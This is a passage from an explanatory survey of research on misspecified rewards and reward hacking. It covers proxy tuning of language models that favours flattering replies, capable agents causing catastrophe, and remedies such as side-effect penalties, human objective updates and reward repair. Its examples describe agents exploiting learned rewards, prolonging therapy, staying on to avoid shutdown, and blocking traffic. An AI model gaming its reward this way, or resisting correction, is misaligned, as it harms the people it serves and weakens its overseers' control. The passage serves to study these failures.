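The usual way of learning rewards from comparisons can produce this mistake because it assumes that people judge only by the reward so far. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider where the behavior is heading, and compare single steps from the same starting point, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward, even with unlimited data. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this leads to the worst outcome when M is above about 1.01.

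An agent trained with a learned reward did something similar in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it could keep collecting the learned reward for being on the ladder, whereas reaching the goal ended the game. The danger is greatest when high-reward states are hard to revisit and some low-reward states that lead to them are easy to revisit. Potential shaping, described earlier, avoids the problem because it takes the bonus back when the agent leaves the state.

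Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI's learned reward gives credit for each short success, it could keep assigning one-minute exercises, because a cured patient stops coming and the reward ends. Similarly, an agent rewarded for steps toward being shut down might stay on to keep taking them. The three-state theorem doesn't cover these cases, and a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

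### A very capable agent with a fixed objective

The agent in the three-state example does harm because it is good at maximizing the wrong objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to prevent this. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works, receives an objective at the outset, and picks the policy with the highest expected score. The objective is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores only the outcome, not how the agent brought it about.

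The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. In the first, the agent follows a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. In the second, a highly capable robot maximizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes, and might rearrange the world beyond recognition. An outcome is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

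To stay above the threshold V†, the objective has to carry at least this much information about what the designer wants:

bits ≥ D(V† ‖ V₊) / p

V₊ is the value of the second baseline, with negative outcomes counted as zero. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability V† with one that lands heads with probability V₊. p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. If V† = 0.5 and V₊ = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The designer then needs at least 4,000 bits if p is one in a thousand, and 4 million if p is one in a million.

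The division by p is there because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to identify safe alternatives too, roughly 1/p of them.

Marklund and colleagues expect the number of bits to be prohibitive in practice, but this relies on the theorem's strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real preferences don't fit that assumption. If the person in the office is happy with 90 staples, she is almost certainly happy with 91, and an objective can convey both facts at once. The theorem also assumes that her preferences are independent of what the agent can achieve. The theorem therefore shows how a catastrophe could come from competence rather than incompetence, but it doesn't establish how many bits a designer would need to specify human values.

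A second theorem shows that a poor objective can still be useful to a less capable agent. Some objective, combined with some limit on the agent, does better than the best uninformed policy, however few bits the designer provides. The limit is a penalty for moving away from uninformed policies. The theorem requires that some of the best-looking uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't provide a way to find the right limit or estimate the gain.

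Developers already limit their systems in similar ways, by stopping training early or by keeping a model close to the one they started from. They also usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so it isn't explicitly optimising an objective while people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when a frozen system is safe, since it might still behave as if it were optimising one.

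### Language models tuned to a proxy

For language models, we can calculate the loss from a wrong objective exactly, at least if training works perfectly. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study the standard approach, which maximizes

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the base model

The base model is the model before this stage of training, and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. A smaller λ means more aggressive tuning. The ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability of each reply by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the results to add up to one.

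Let r* be the true reward and N the proxy's error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true one. Tuning to the proxy then amounts to taking the model tuned to r* and multiplying the probability of each reply again, this time by exp(N/λ). Their formula for the loss in true reward can be written as

loss = −Cov(r*, w), where w = exp(N/λ) / average of exp(N/λ)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance and the average are both over replies from the model tuned to the true reward. The loss is large when the proxy overrates bad replies. If the proxy overrates every reply by the same amount, w is always 1 and the loss is zero.

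For example, suppose half of the base model's replies are good and have a true reward of 1. Another 49% are poor and have a true reward of 0. The last 1% are flattering but useless, so their true reward is also 0, but their proxy reward is 2.

| λ | Average true reward, tuned to the true reward | Tuned to the proxy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
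| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The base model averages 0.5, so gentle tuning to this proxy clearly improves on it, while aggressive tuning is much worse than no tuning. The proxy is wrong about only one reply in a hundred, but with λ = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of a flattering reply relative to a poor one by exp(20), or almost 500 million. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ. More precisely, the reweighting grows exponentially, while the loss levels off once nearly every reply is bad.

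A common defense is to train several reward models and average their scores. If their errors are independent and cancel out on average, the result approaches what the true reward would produce, at a rate of 1/√n for n models. If they share an error, the result converges just as fast to a model tuned to that error. Reward models often share errors because developers tend to build them from the same base model. If none of the people who supplied the ratings considered some value, every reward model trained on those ratings is also likely to miss it.

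The formula describes perfect training, and three widely used training methods fell well short of that in the experiments, which also didn't measure the loss from wrong rewards. A developer can still use the formula to estimate that loss from the base model's replies before any tuning. The estimate requires true scores for those replies, so it can help a developer choose between proxies when a trusted measure exists but is expensive to use. It can't reveal a value that both the proxies and the trusted measure leave out.

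### Updating the objective along the way

All of these results assume the objective stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a human who looks at the world at regular intervals and either gives the assistant a new proxy or switches it off. This alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the assistant might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy leaves out, for a tiny gain in something it includes, before she can react. In the worst case, her best choice is to switch it off at once.

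They therefore assume that the assistant is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute outside the proxy only to raise one inside it. The human can then do well by naming the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, the ones she currently cares about most. As long as the world stays close to its state when she chose them, any gain in the proxy is a real gain for her. She has to choose again before the world moves too far from that state, so the assistant mustn't change it faster than she can respond. The guarantee no longer holds when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

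She can do better still if the assistant leaves everything outside the proxy exactly as it was. She then names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, lets the assistant rebalance them, and repeats. In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level, so she should pair the lowest attribute with the highest:

| Step | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
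|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Rebalance revenue and diversity | 4.9 | 4 | 4.9 | 6 | 19.8 |
| Rebalance engagement and well-being | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 19.996 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best outcome if each attribute has constant or diminishing returns and uses up the resource at a constant or rising rate. The proxy never includes more than two attributes at a time, yet the total almost reaches 20 after two steps.

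The method requires the human to see the whole state of the world, including what the current proxy leaves out, and to know how much she cares about each attribute at that moment. It helps someone who could name any of her values but can't write them all down at once, but not someone who hasn't noticed that the community's well-being is falling. The assistant must also let her change its objective and be able to avoid affecting many things nobody has described to it.

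### Keeping many objectives achievable

If the person will eventually say what she wants, the assistant can avoid closing off options until then. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this as a *delayed specification* game, in which the person tells the assistant her complete reward function at a random time and the assistant learns nothing about what she wants before then. They compare the assistant to a restaurant that should prepare for a range of orders before its first customer arrives.

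They prove that the best policy balances the average reward it earns before she speaks against how well it can pursue whatever she might then ask for. If she has the same probability p of speaking at every step, the assistant should act as though the reward for being in state s were

(1 − p) × average reward of s + p × average of the best total achievable from s

Both averages are over the objectives she might have. The assistant also discounts the future by an extra factor of 1 − p. This turns a POMDP into an ordinary planning problem.

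In the office example, acting at once is worth 50 and acting with full knowledge of θ is worth 67.8. If the assistant can act only once and she will reveal θ in the next round, it should wait whenever a reward in that round is worth more than 74% of the same reward now.

The averages can include objectives that nobody has named. Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation, an existing method that penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve 20 randomly generated objectives. A random objective gives every state an arbitrary reward, so it can represent any preference about the states that the agent's model distinguishes. If the model includes noise, some of these objectives will depend on it.

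In one of two small grids, the quickest route pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner. In the other, it led the agent to bump into a person walking back and forth. The researchers revealed the true objective after ten steps and scored the agent on the reward it had earned plus the most it could still earn. They compared this agent with one that only pursued its target, using 1,000 new random objectives for each grid.

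| | Crate | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives on which the cautious agent did better | 78% | 49% |
| Average advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Advantage if the side effect was bad | 472 | 495 |
| Advantage if it was good and reaching the target was bad | −2 | −20 |

In the second grid, the cautious agent gained nothing on a typical random objective. The last two rows are better evidence for caution, because the agent gained a lot when the side effect mattered and lost little under the opposite objective.

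The game assumes that the human will know her complete reward function and state it without error, and that the assistant can't affect when she does so. But someone who forgot to mention the noise once may forget again. Turner and colleagues add that it may be unwise to let an assistant keep its options open when it shares a world with people, since it might prevent them from correcting it. They also note that designers find it hard to specify the range of objectives to prepare for. Leike and colleagues made a similar point about the prior.

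### Learning a correction from comparisons

A person may notice a problem when she sees it, even if she wouldn't have thought to mention it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use this to repair a reward function that someone has already written:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction g is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and asks a person which history she prefers in each of several pairs, one from the agent and one from a reference policy, such as an older system. It then updates g to fit all her answers so far. When the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, training keeps g close to zero for both histories. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, training mainly lowers the score of the history she rejected,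 because written rewards usually go wrong by scoring something bad too highly.

One version's total regret over T rounds is guaranteed to grow roughly as √T if her answers are Boltzmann-rational and the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The guarantee therefore holds if the designer gave a feature the wrong weight, even zero, but not if a feature is missing from the list of known features.

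The version in the experiments leaves out a search step that this guarantee needs, so a weaker guarantee applies. Once the agent's policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This weaker guarantee assumes that the person never makes a mistake and judges each history by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones, but the simulated people in the experiments made random mistakes and judged by total reward.

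Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with badly flawed rewards:

| Task | What the written reward gets wrong | What the agent does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin | Puts financial cost ahead of health | Saves money at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
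| Driving a fleet of cars | Counts average speed, not travel time | Blocks the on-ramp so that others can't merge | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

With the number of comparisons allowed in the experiments, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on all four tasks. It also beat the reference policy every time. It did at least as well as the alternatives even when the reference policy was a random, untrained network. Each result is an average over only three runs.

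In the tomato task, the reward learned from scratch was trained on 1,800 comparisons in which visiting more tomatoes was always better. It gave credit for every visit, including repeat visits, rather than for keeping the tomatoes watered, so the agent stayed at one tomato and left the others dry. The repaired rewards didn't show this problem, but in the insulin task, training the agent for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the patient's results worse.

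This method requires less of the human than the other two remedies, because she doesn't have to name the missing value or know her whole reward function. But her judgments have to reflect that value. Someone comparing two production records from the office can't object to noise that the records don't show, and g can correct for noise only if the assistant measures it. The method also needs many comparisons. At 30 seconds each, one round of the pandemic task would take a person about 52 hours, and each history in it covers 192 decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the answers because collecting so many from experts would have been too expensive.
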